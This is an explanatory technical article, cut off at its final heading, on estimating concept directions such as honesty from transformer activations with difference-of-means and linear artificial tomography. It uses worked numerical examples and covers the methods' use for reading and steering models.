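# Difference-of-Means and Linear Artificial Tomography: Extracting Concept Directions from Transformer Activations

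## What is a concept direction, and what is needed to estimate one?

A concept direction is a vector in the internal space of a neural network along which, in theory, the presence of a concept such as honesty or sentiment varies. Researchers estimate one by running a language model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, recording the model's internal numbers, and comparing the two groups of recordings. Difference-of-means (DoM) and linear artificial tomography (LAT) are two simple ways to compare them. DoM subtracts the average recording of one group from the average of the other. LAT, in its usual form, subtracts recordings in pairs and takes the direction along which those differences vary most. Each method returns a single vector, which researchers use to measure how strongly a concept is present while a model processes new text, and to push the model's behaviour towards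 or away from the concept.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as computing something from the current vector at a token and adding the result back to that vector. They call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

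Components called attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's. In models that generate text from left to right, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so within a sentence, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A sentence of 12 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 12 × 32 = 384 activations, each a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The individual numbers have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and the model's weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This is one reason to study directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates, instead of single coordinates.

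### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtracting activations from one another is informative only if concepts combine inside the model in a fairly simple way. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that they do. In its common form, an activation h is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one concept, and each x measures how strongly that concept is present. If w₁ is the direction for honesty, changing the text from dishonest to honest raises x₁ without changing the other terms.

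Chris Olah noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this formula conflates two claims. The first is that every concept occupies a single dimension. The second is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so they combine by addition and a stronger presence means a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and most interpretability methods could still work if the first were false.

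Not every concept corresponds to a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calculations such as which day comes some number of days after another. No single vector can therefore represent "day of the week". When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early-layer activation around the weekday circle at constant speed, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and shifted quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states rather than a continuous circle. Similarly, examples of honesty and dishonesty determine only the two ends of the line between them,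 and treating the points in between as "somewhat honest" is a further assumption.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The weekday circles refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. The survey therefore proposes limiting each claim to one concept, in one model, at one location in the model, on one dataset. The result can also depend on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%.

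The hypothesis does not require each concept to have a dedicated neuron or the directions to be perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear function must be able to recover each one. As Lee and colleagues stress, the hypothesis also does not guarantee that later layers use a concept that can be linearly decoded from an activation.

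### Contrastive pairs

The running example is honesty. A contrastive pair consists of two texts that match as closely as possible in everything except the concept. One text might read "Speak as an honest person would. The Earth orbits the Sun", and the other "Speak as a dishonest person would. The Earth orbits the Sun". Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, built similar honesty examples by taking true statements from an existing dataset and instructing the model to be honest in one condition and dishonest in the other.

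The additive formula explains why matching helps. If h⁺ is the activation for the honest text and h⁻ is the activation for the dishonest one, then astronomy, English grammar and sentence length contribute roughly the same terms to both, and these terms cancel in the difference vector d = h⁺ − h⁻. This leaves some multiple of the honesty direction, plus the contribution of anything else that differs between the texts. Unmatched collections of honest and dishonest texts can also work, but only if their topics are unrelated to the labels, so that differences in topic average out over many examples.

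Matched texts always differ in something besides the concept. The two texts above, for example, also differ in the words "honest" and "dishonest". This difference recurs in every pair, so more pairs of the same kind won't remove it, and neither DoM nor LAT can separate it from honesty.

Honesty is also different from truthfulness. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it believes, so a model with mistaken beliefs can be honest but untruthful. Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied truth in *The Geometry of Truth*, using plain factual statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", with no instruction about how to behave. A direction from their data may well be related to one from the honesty pairs, but the two are estimates of different things.

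### Choices that come before the estimator

Before applying DoM or LAT, a researcher has to choose the texts, the prompt wording, the token and the layer. Two teams using the same formula can get different vectors if any of these choices differ.

The choice of texts matters most when a second property correlates with the concept. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of their statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigned to the text. For negated versions of the same statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction fitted only to the statements without negation could therefore capture probability instead of truth. Classifiers trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better to other datasets.

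*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a direction from one setting often fails in another. The estimated direction may include a property that happened to accompany the concept in the original texts, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two settings, for example in blunt harmful requests and in harmful requests framed as role-play. More varied data helps with the first problem, but it does not produce a single correct direction where the model has several.

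Zou and colleagues report that LAT typically needs only 5 to 128 examples. The wording around the examples had a large effect in their experiments. They place each text in a template that asks about the concept and ends in a phrase such as "The amount of honesty is", so that the model is about to give a judgement when they record the activation. On a task about which of two scenarios is preferable, accuracy fell sharply when they left out the template.

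Activations are usually taken from the last token, since it can draw on the whole text and comes immediately before the model's prediction, but they can also be averaged over several tokens. For behaviours such as honesty, which occur over the course of a reply, Zou and colleagues record an activation at every token of the response. To choose a token, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a false statement, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the activation from a matching true statement, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". The statement's last word and the full stop after it were among the influential positions. The choice between these two mattered because the strongest pattern in the activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

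Estimating a concept direction also requires choosing a layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes the dominant practice as picking the single "best layer", where the two classes separate most clearly. This layer is often near the middle of the network, and the choice affects how well DoM and LAT agree.

### Reading a concept

To read a concept from a new text, a researcher records the activation h at the chosen token and layer and takes its dot product with the direction v:

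score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

The subscripts number the d coordinates of each vector. The result is the projection score, which is high when the activation lies far along the direction. Using the score to classify an example requires a threshold, such as the midpoint between the average scores of the honest and the dishonest examples. With a direction from LAT, Zou and colleagues could tell in over 90% of held-out cases whether they had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest.

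Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a good direction can have low accuracy if the threshold is badly placed. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three honest texts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three dishonest texts score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The honest text scores higher in eight of the nine possible honest–dishonest pairs, the exception being 0.3 and 0.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the direction separates the classes well but points the wrong way.

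A high score shows that an activation resembles the positive examples, but the resemblance can be superficial. Zou and colleagues built an indicator for immorality and applied it to a reply in which a model refused to use a gun on a group of children. The indicator still gave high scores to the words "use the gun".

### Steering with a direction

Steering means changing activations while the model runs. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the direction, replacing h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Another is to remove the direction altogether by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

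h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. After this operation, the projection score is zero. When Zou and colleagues subtracted an honesty direction from a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, the model said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the direction to a model they had prompted to lie made it answer correctly.

A direction that reads a concept accurately may not steer the model well. In the same paper's experiments on how desirable a scenario is, the direction from logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) had the highest reading accuracy of the methods compared, yet adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. Lee and colleagues describe this gap between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses. Because of it, reading and steering need separate tests.

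### Covariance, principal components and cosine similarity

Picture each activation as a point, and a few hundred of them as a cloud. The cloud's centre is the mean, x̄. Its shape is the business of the covariance matrix, which for n points x₁, …, xₙ is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀCu is the variance of the points along u, or how widely they spread in that direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the u with the largest variance. If the cloud of points is shaped like a cigar, the first principal component runs along its long axis. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance is the same along u and −u, so a researcher needs some labelled examples to decide which of the two points towards "honest".

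PCA doesn't use labels; it finds the largest source of variation in the data, whatever it is. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the top two components. In the smallest model (7 billion parameters), statements comparing two numbers instead grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

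Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.5 to an angle of 60 degrees. Cosine similarity is convenient here because it ignores length, and the length of a DoM vector depends on how far apart the classes are, while PCA conventionally returns a vector of length 1.

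### Origins

The idea that directions carry meaning goes back at least to the word embeddings of 2013, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the idea to examine image classifiers. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". As a check, they sorted pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a vector for "CEO", and pinstripes ranked highest. They warned that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and rejected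 any concept whose measured influence on the image classifier's output was inconsistent. DoM and LAT have the same weakness, since either will return a vector for almost any two sets of text.

Both methods became popular largely through papers from October 2023. Zou and colleagues introduced LAT, by analogy with brain imaging, as part of what they called representation engineering. They used the name for the whole procedure, from designing the texts to fitting a linear model, which can be a difference of means. They mostly used PCA on difference vectors, and people now use "LAT" to mean that version. Marks and Tegmark argued for the plain difference of means, which they found about as accurate as more complex classifiers in larger models, and better at changing what a model treats as true. They credit earlier work that had already used it to shift activations. In 2026, Karlekar and colleagues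 listed difference-of-means and logistic regression as two standard methods for extracting a concept direction.

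## How does difference-of-means work?

Difference-of-means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive examples and returns the resulting vector. It is also called difference-in-means, mean-diff, DiffMean or mass-mean. It requires no training and has no settings to tune.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a layer and a token position, run the model on every labelled text, and record the activation there.
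2. Average the activations of the positive examples to get m⁺, and those of the negative examples to get m⁻.
3. Subtract: μ = m⁺ − m⁻.
4. If only the direction matters, divide μ by its length.
5. To classify new texts, choose a threshold for the projection score h · μ. The simplest is the score of the point midway between the two averages, t = μ · (m⁺ + m⁻)/2.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and two honest texts gave (7, 5) and (5, 3) while two dishonest texts gave (3, −1) and (1, 1). The averages are m⁺ = (6, 4) and m⁻ = (2, 0), so their difference is μ = (4, 4). The midpoint between the averages is (4, 2), and its score, 4×4 + 4×2 = 24, is the threshold. The honest texts score 48 and 32 and the dishonest ones both score 8, so the threshold separates them. A fifth activation, (6, 1), scores 28 and is therefore classified as honest.

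Normalising μ would divide every score and the threshold by its length, about 5.66, so no classification would change. The length matters for steering, though. Adding the unnormalised μ to the average dishonest activation gives exactly the average honest activation, so μ is a natural unit of steering strength.

Other thresholds are possible. Karlekar and colleagues fit theirs to labelled data. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, uses the threshold that maximises the share of positives above it minus the share of negatives above it. Some probes resemble DoM but score activations differently. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) subtract the activation's cosine similarity to m⁻ from its cosine similarity to m⁺. The fifth activation scores −0.07 by this method, so they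 would classify it as dishonest.

### Labels, pairs and sign

DoM needs to know which class each text belongs to, but not which texts form a pair. If the data do consist of n matched pairs, the average of the difference vectors equals the difference of the averages:

(1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁻ = m⁺ − m⁻

In the example, pairing (7, 5) with (3, −1) and (5, 3) with (1, 1) gives the differences (4, 6) and (4, 2), which average to (4, 4). Swapping the partners gives (6, 4) and (2, 4), which also average to (4, 4). The choice of pairs therefore doesn't affect the result, and matching the texts helps only by balancing topics and phrasings between the classes.

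The classes can also differ in size because DoM averages each one separately, which is useful when positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained other probes, not DoM, on between one and ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. With DoM, the extra negatives would make m⁻ precise but would not improve m⁺, so nearly all the sampling error in μ would come from the few positives.

The labels determine the sign of μ. If a researcher labels the dishonest texts as positive, DoM returns (−4, −4), and a high score means dishonesty. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, treats the sign as purely a labelling convention and compares DoM directions from different layers by the absolute value of their cosine. A direction that reversed completely between two layers would therefore count as unchanged.

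### Linear discriminant analysis

DoM uses only the averages and ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter around them. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes the scatter into account. It starts from the within-class covariance Σ, computed after subtracting from each activation the average of its own class. It then looks for the direction w whose scores separate the classes most clearly relative to the spread inside them, which means maximising

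(w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The solution is w = Σ⁻¹μ, or any multiple of it. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the parts of μ along directions of large scatter and enlarges the parts along directions of small scatter. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

DoM and LDA give the same direction when the scatter is equal in every direction, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix and multiplying μ by Σ⁻¹ only changes its length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this condition as equal and spherical class covariances. The two directions also coincide under a weaker condition, which is that μ lies along one of the principal axes of the scatter.

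The four activations above meet the spherical condition. Each lies one unit from its class average in both coordinates, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, and Σ is the identity matrix. DoM is therefore the best linear classifier for Gaussian classes with these averages and this scatter. The midpoint is also the best threshold, provided that honest and dishonest texts are equally common. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, write out the full rule, which gives the log-odds that a text is positive as

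w · h − w · (m⁺ + m⁻)/2 + log(π⁺/π⁻)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the proportions of the two classes. (They write the middle term in an equivalent form.) For the fifth activation and equal classes, the log-odds are 28 − 24 = 4, or a 98% probability of honesty. If only one text in a hundred were honest, the last term would be −4.6 and the log-odds about −0.6, so the same activation would more likely be dishonest.

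### An example where the discriminant does better

Now suppose that the first coordinate also varies with the topic, so that each activation lies six units, instead of one, from its class average in that coordinate. The honest activations become (12, 5) and (0, 3), and the dishonest ones (8, −1) and (−4, 1). The class averages are unchanged, so DoM still returns (4, 4) with a threshold of 24.

| Activation | Class | DoM score (threshold 24) | LDA score (threshold 76) |
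|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 5) | honest | 68 | 192 |
| (0, 3) | honest | 12 | 108 |
| (8, −1) | dishonest | 28 | −28 |
| (−4, 1) | dishonest | −12 | 32 |

DoM gets two of the four wrong. No other threshold would fix both errors, because a dishonest text scores higher than an honest one. LDA divides the coordinates of μ by the within-class variances, which are now 36 and 1, and gets (1/9, 4), which is the direction (1, 36). With this direction, the midpoint threshold classifies all four correctly. LDA also reclassifies the fifth activation, (6, 1), as dishonest, with a score of 42.

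Four points are too few to estimate an error rate. But if the classes were Gaussian distributions with these averages and variances, DoM would classify about 74% of new examples correctly with its threshold at the midpoint, and LDA would classify about 98% correctly.

LDA's vector, (1, 36), is a filter that weights the coordinates to cancel as much irrelevant variation as possible. DoM's vector, (4, 4), is called a pattern because it describes how the average activation changes when the concept changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) connects the two using a result from brain imaging. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled, gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example, this matrix has variances of 40 and 5 and a covariance of 4 between the coordinates. Multiplying it by (1, 36) gives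 (184, 184), which points the same way as (4, 4).

### Trained classifiers and the covariance-corrected version

Most trained linear classifiers behave more like the filter. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to reduce prediction error, and Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes of equal covariance, it arrives at the LDA direction. Real datasets often have fewer examples than dimensions, so many directions separate the training examples perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that in this case, logistic regression with a weak penalty on large weights tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The few examples nearest the boundary determine that direction, whereas in DoM every example in a class counts equally.

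Marks and Tegmark use a hypothetical model to show why DoM can recover a truth direction that logistic regression misses. The model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. The unrelated feature varies from statement to statement but has the same average among true and false statements, so it cancels when DoM subtracts one mean from the other, leaving the truth direction. Logistic regression instead finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from the other feature.

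For classifying more statements of the same kind, the tilt is an advantage. Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of their probe. Both keep μ as the candidate truth direction, and both pass the score through the logistic function σ, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

- plain: σ(μ · h)
- covariance-corrected: σ(μᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Centring the data first makes the threshold zero. The corrected version of difference-of-means (DoM) coincides with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The correction can be understood as whitening the data, then doing an ordinary DoM projection in the new coordinates. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the within-class scatter is equal in every direction. In the stretched example, it divides the first coordinate by six and leaves the second unchanged, which undoes the stretching.

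Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. They use the plain version on other datasets because Σ describes the irrelevant variation in one dataset, and a correction fitted to statements about cities may be wrong for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

### Estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions

In D dimensions, DoM requires 2D averages, while LDA also needs a covariance matrix with D(D+1)/2 separate entries. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 dimensions, that is 6,144 averages compared with 4.7 million matrix entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because in some directions the sample does not vary within either class and LDA would have to divide by zero.

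The estimated covariance matrix can be inaccurate even with several times more examples than dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues consider an ideal case in which the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated variances along the matrix's principal axes range from about 0.37 to 1.94. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates. With the 1.2 million examples in their full training set, the range narrows to 0.90–1.10.

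They also measured the effect on a real task, detecting whether a model's own answer to a trivia question was correct. Moving from 20,000 examples to the full set raised the test AUROC of LDA from 0.56 to 0.61 on Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.60 to 0.63 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Correcting each coordinate only for its own variance, and so ignoring the correlations between coordinates, requires far fewer numbers but lowered validation AUROC from a range of 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

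Few researchers have a million labelled examples of honesty. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

When λ is very large, Σ has almost no effect and the result is DoM. As λ falls, the correction grows stronger. DoM and LDA are thus two ends of one family, and Sadeghi and Becker measured performance along it for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters, using fewer examples than dimensions. Reading worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60–0.89 for DoM. Steering worked best nearer the DoM end. Reducing λ to zero is not advisable with so few examples, because the formula then keeps only the part of μ along which the training examples have no within-class variation, and that part reflects the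 sample more than the concept.

### The worst-case argument for steering

DoM can be a mediocre classifier, so its success in steering needs a separate explanation. Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI proposed one in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023).

Suppose the model computes the concept from an activation h with a linear function η(h) = β · h + α, whose weights β are unknown. The model's concept may differ from the researcher's, and the labels may contain errors. Belrose assumes only that η predicts the labels with lower loss than the best constant guess. The loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction, must be convex and never increase as a prediction moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for training classifiers meet both conditions.

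It follows that β · μ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the average output of η would be no higher for honest texts than for dishonest ones. Replacing every output with the average for its class would not raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not raise it either, since this would move no honest output down and no dishonest output up. The output would then be constant, so η could not have been better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with a positive dot product with μ satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of α. The assumption therefore restricts the direction of β only to one half of the space.

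Adding a unit vector u to the activation with strength a changes η by a(β · u). If β were known, the best u would be β scaled to length 1. When β is unknown, only the direction of μ increases η for every permitted β. For any other direction, some permitted β makes η decrease. In the stretched example, β might point along (10, −9). Its dot product with DoM's (4, 4) is 4, so steering with DoM would slightly increase the model's reading of honesty. Its dot product with LDA's (1, 36) is −314, so steering with LDA would reduce it.

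The "worst-case optimal" guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also requires η to be linear, but the later layers of a transformer are not. Nor does it limit side effects. If the labels correlate with another property, such as how probable the text is, a model that depends on that property also satisfies the assumption, so the edit will shift that property too.

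The theorem also doesn't show that DoM is a good direction for reading. It compares only vectors to add, while a direction for reading has to rank new examples correctly. Belrose's post notes that DoM has also been reliable for reading concepts when the test data differed from the training data, but leaves the theoretical explanation to future work.

The DoM direction can also be used to remove a concept. If two classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess. Projecting out the DoM direction makes the averages equal. In the example, it moves both (6, 4) and (2, 0) to (1, −1). Projecting out LDA's direction, (1, 36), leaves the averages almost four units apart, so another linear classifier could still recover the concept.

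### FastCAV and PatCAV

Two methods from research on image models are DoM under other names. *FastCAV* (2025) computes concept activation vectors (CAVs) faster than training a linear classifier does. It subtracts the mean of all activations from the mean of the positive ones. Pattern-based CAV (PatCAV) starts from the distinction between filters and patterns and computes Cov(h, y)/Var(y), where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones.

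Zaigrajew and colleagues worked out why the methods agree. With equally many examples in each class, the overall average is (m⁺ + m⁻)/2, so FastCAV returns

m⁺ − (m⁺ + m⁻)/2 = (m⁺ − m⁻)/2 = μ/2

Scaling to length 1 removes the factor of one half. With unequal classes, the factor becomes the proportion of negative examples, so the direction is the same. For PatCAV, another post from EleutherAI gives the identity Cov(h, y) = Var(y) μ, which holds for any class proportions, and dividing by Var(y) leaves μ.

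In the first example, the average of all four activations is (4, 2), so FastCAV gives (6, 4) − (4, 2) = (2, 2). The covariance of the activations with the labels is (1, 1) and the variance of the labels is 1/4, so PatCAV gives (4, 4). In the experiments of Zaigrajew and colleagues, the vectors from the three methods had cosine similarities above 0.99, and the small differences came from rounding errors. Their near-identical scores in a benchmark should therefore count as one result for DoM, not three independent results.

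## How does linear artificial tomography work?

Zou and colleagues divide linear artificial tomography (LAT) into three steps, as in a brain-imaging study. They design a stimulus, collect activations and fit a linear model, usually PCA on differences between activations.

### Step 1: designing the stimulus

Zou and colleagues use one kind of template for concepts and another for functions. A concept is something the model can recognise in a text, such as truthfulness or happiness. A function is something the model does, such as lying or following instructions.

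The template for a concept prompts the model to judge how much of that concept is present in a text. The template for truthfulness begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", continues with a question and an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The surrounding wording stays the same across answers that vary in truthfulness.

For a function, the template includes an instruction on how the model should behave. In the honesty experiment, the instruction is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a dishonest person". The same factual statement follows either instruction, where the model's reply would go. This works only if the model follows instructions, so the researchers use chat models for functions.

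The choice of template can matter even within one topic. For morality, the concept template is a prompt to consider how acceptable an action is, while the function template is an instruction to act as a highly moral or immoral person. Zou and colleagues found that the function template was better for tracking the model's own tendency to behave immorally.

One limitation of the honesty template is that all of its statements are true, including those that follow the instruction to be dishonest. The "dishonest" activations therefore come from a model processing a true statement in a dishonest role, not from a model telling a lie. A direction fitted to them might represent the role more than the act of lying, so it needs testing on lies the model tells without being instructed to.

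Choosing the template's wording seems to involve some trial and error. The template for finding a direction for utility (how desirable a scenario is) uses the word "happiness". For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Zou and colleagues asked smaller models about the correctness of an answer and larger models about its plausibility.

The texts for a concept do not need labels at this stage. The researchers mostly used unlabelled datasets, and sometimes texts that a model had written. One of their stimulus sets for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, consisted of five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They also think that avoiding human labels keeps annotators' errors from distorting the direction if a model understands a concept better than people do.

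### Step 2: collecting activations

For a concept, LAT reads activations at the last token of the template by default, but Zou and colleagues also tried the token that names the concept. In their utility experiments, the token "happiness" gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token did so in the middle and later layers.

Misleading hints often reduced LAT's accuracy less at the concept token than at the last token. When the prompt included a user's guess about the answer, accuracy on utility with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat fell from 76.5% to 74.6% at the concept token, "happiness", and from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token. On science questions from the ARC dataset, however, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy at the final piece of the word "truthfulness" (71.9% to 51.3%) than at the last token (77.2% to 59.8%).

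For a function such as honesty, linear artificial tomography uses every token of the reply, so a 12-token reply yields 12 activations under the honest instruction and 12 under the dishonest one. All of them contribute to the same direction, so a few texts can supply many pairs. vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a tutorial for a steering library called repeng, similarly cuts each of about 300 simple facts at many points, always leaving off the end so that the model has something to complete. These pairs are not independent, however, since many contain the same fact.

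When the model writes the texts, the two members of a pair may differ in length. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* when they looked for a direction between slow, careful reasoning and fast reasoning. They kept only the opening of each solution and cut the slow one to about the same length as the fast one, so that the difference in activations would not include the token's position in the text. Using only the openings also excluded signals that the reasoning was about to end, which might have made the steered model stop too soon. Taking activations at the last token of the opening generally gave better steering than taking them at its first token or at the end of the whole solution.

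LAT fits a separate direction at each layer, and the researcher then chooses which layer or layers to use. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues chose the layer using a handful of labelled validation examples. In one setting with the 13-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer had an accuracy of 54.2%, while the best layer in hindsight reached 64.2%. Choosing a layer with a small validation set may therefore miss a direction that works well.

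### Step 3: fitting the direction

The appendix of the paper describes the construction with PCA:

1. Arrange the texts in pairs.
2. Within each pair, subtract one activation from the other.
3. Normalise the differences.
4. Run PCA on them and keep the first principal component, v, which the paper calls the reading vector.
5. Use labelled examples to choose between v and −v.
6. Score a new activation h by its dot product with v.

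In the first DoM example, the honest texts gave activations of (7, 5) and (5, 3), and the dishonest ones gave (3, −1) and (1, 1). Subtracting dishonest from honest in the first pair gives (7, 5) − (3, −1) = (4, 6). Subtracting in the opposite order in the second pair gives (1, 1) − (5, 3) = (−4, −2). PCA first subtracts the average of these two differences, (0, 2), leaving (4, 4) and (−4, −4). Both lie on the same line through the origin, so the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71).

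PCA could equally well return (−0.71, −0.71). With that vector, the honest text would score lower than the dishonest one in both pairs, so the researcher would reverse its sign. With the sign reversed, the honest texts score 8.5 and 5.7, and both dishonest texts score 1.4.

Here, LAT gives the same direction as DoM, (4, 4), but this is guaranteed only because there are exactly two pairs and one of them is reversed. With more pairs, the two methods can differ. LAT's vector also has a length of 1, so unlike μ it gives no natural unit for steering. The 2023 post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* therefore sets the steering strength for every method at each layer to half the length of the DoM vector.

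### Which examples form a pair?

For functions, a pair consists of the same text under the two opposite instructions. For concepts, Zou and colleagues say that a pair should ideally contain one positive and one negative example, but that random pairs of unlabelled texts also work.

If the classes are equally common, about half of all random pairs contain two texts of the same class. The difference between the activations for two true answers reflects their topics, phrasing and other details, but not truth versus falsehood. Random pairing can therefore succeed only if the concept is a major source of variation among the activations. The template is meant to ensure this by making the model attend to the concept. When the template is not enough, better pairs help. For the concept of power, the researchers found that pairing scenarios with very different labelled levels of power gave directions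 that generalised better.

The order of subtraction also matters. In the paper's formula for functions, the sign of the difference alternates from one pair to the next:

(−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The appendix similarly recommends shuffling before taking the differences, because this increased the variance that the principal components captured. Shuffling helps because PCA subtracts the average of its inputs. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that average would be the DoM vector, and PCA would remove it.

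### Comparing the paper with the code

Zou and colleagues released their code. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024) adapts the direction-fitting code for another software project and clarifies some points that their paper leaves vague.

The paper's appendix normalises each difference but does not define the operation. If normalising means scaling each difference to length 1, every pair has equal influence. Without scaling, a difference three times as long contributes nine times as much to the variance. In the example above, scaling would change the direction from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.75, 0.66).

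To fit the direction, Floyed's version subtracts the vectors' mean, stores it and runs PCA, without scaling the vectors. This is consistent with another passage in the appendix, where new activations are normalised with parameters saved from the fitting stage. A mean is such a parameter, but scaling each vector to length 1 has none to save, so the paper may be using "normalise" for what is mainly centring.

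To score new text, the code subtracts the stored mean from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with the direction. In the example, the stored mean is (0, 2), so the subtraction lowers every score by 1.4. According to a comment in the code, this doesn't affect comparisons between scores. It wouldn't change the AUROC either, but it would matter if the threshold were zero.

The code chooses each direction's sign by a vote among groups of labelled training examples. A group can contain more than two examples, such as all the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. For each group, the code checks whether the positive example has the highest or the lowest score. It reverses the direction if the lowest is more common, and otherwise keeps it, including when there is a tie. The paper's formula for this step seems to give each stimulus its own sign, but the code computes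 one sign for each direction at each layer.

### Is LAT unsupervised?

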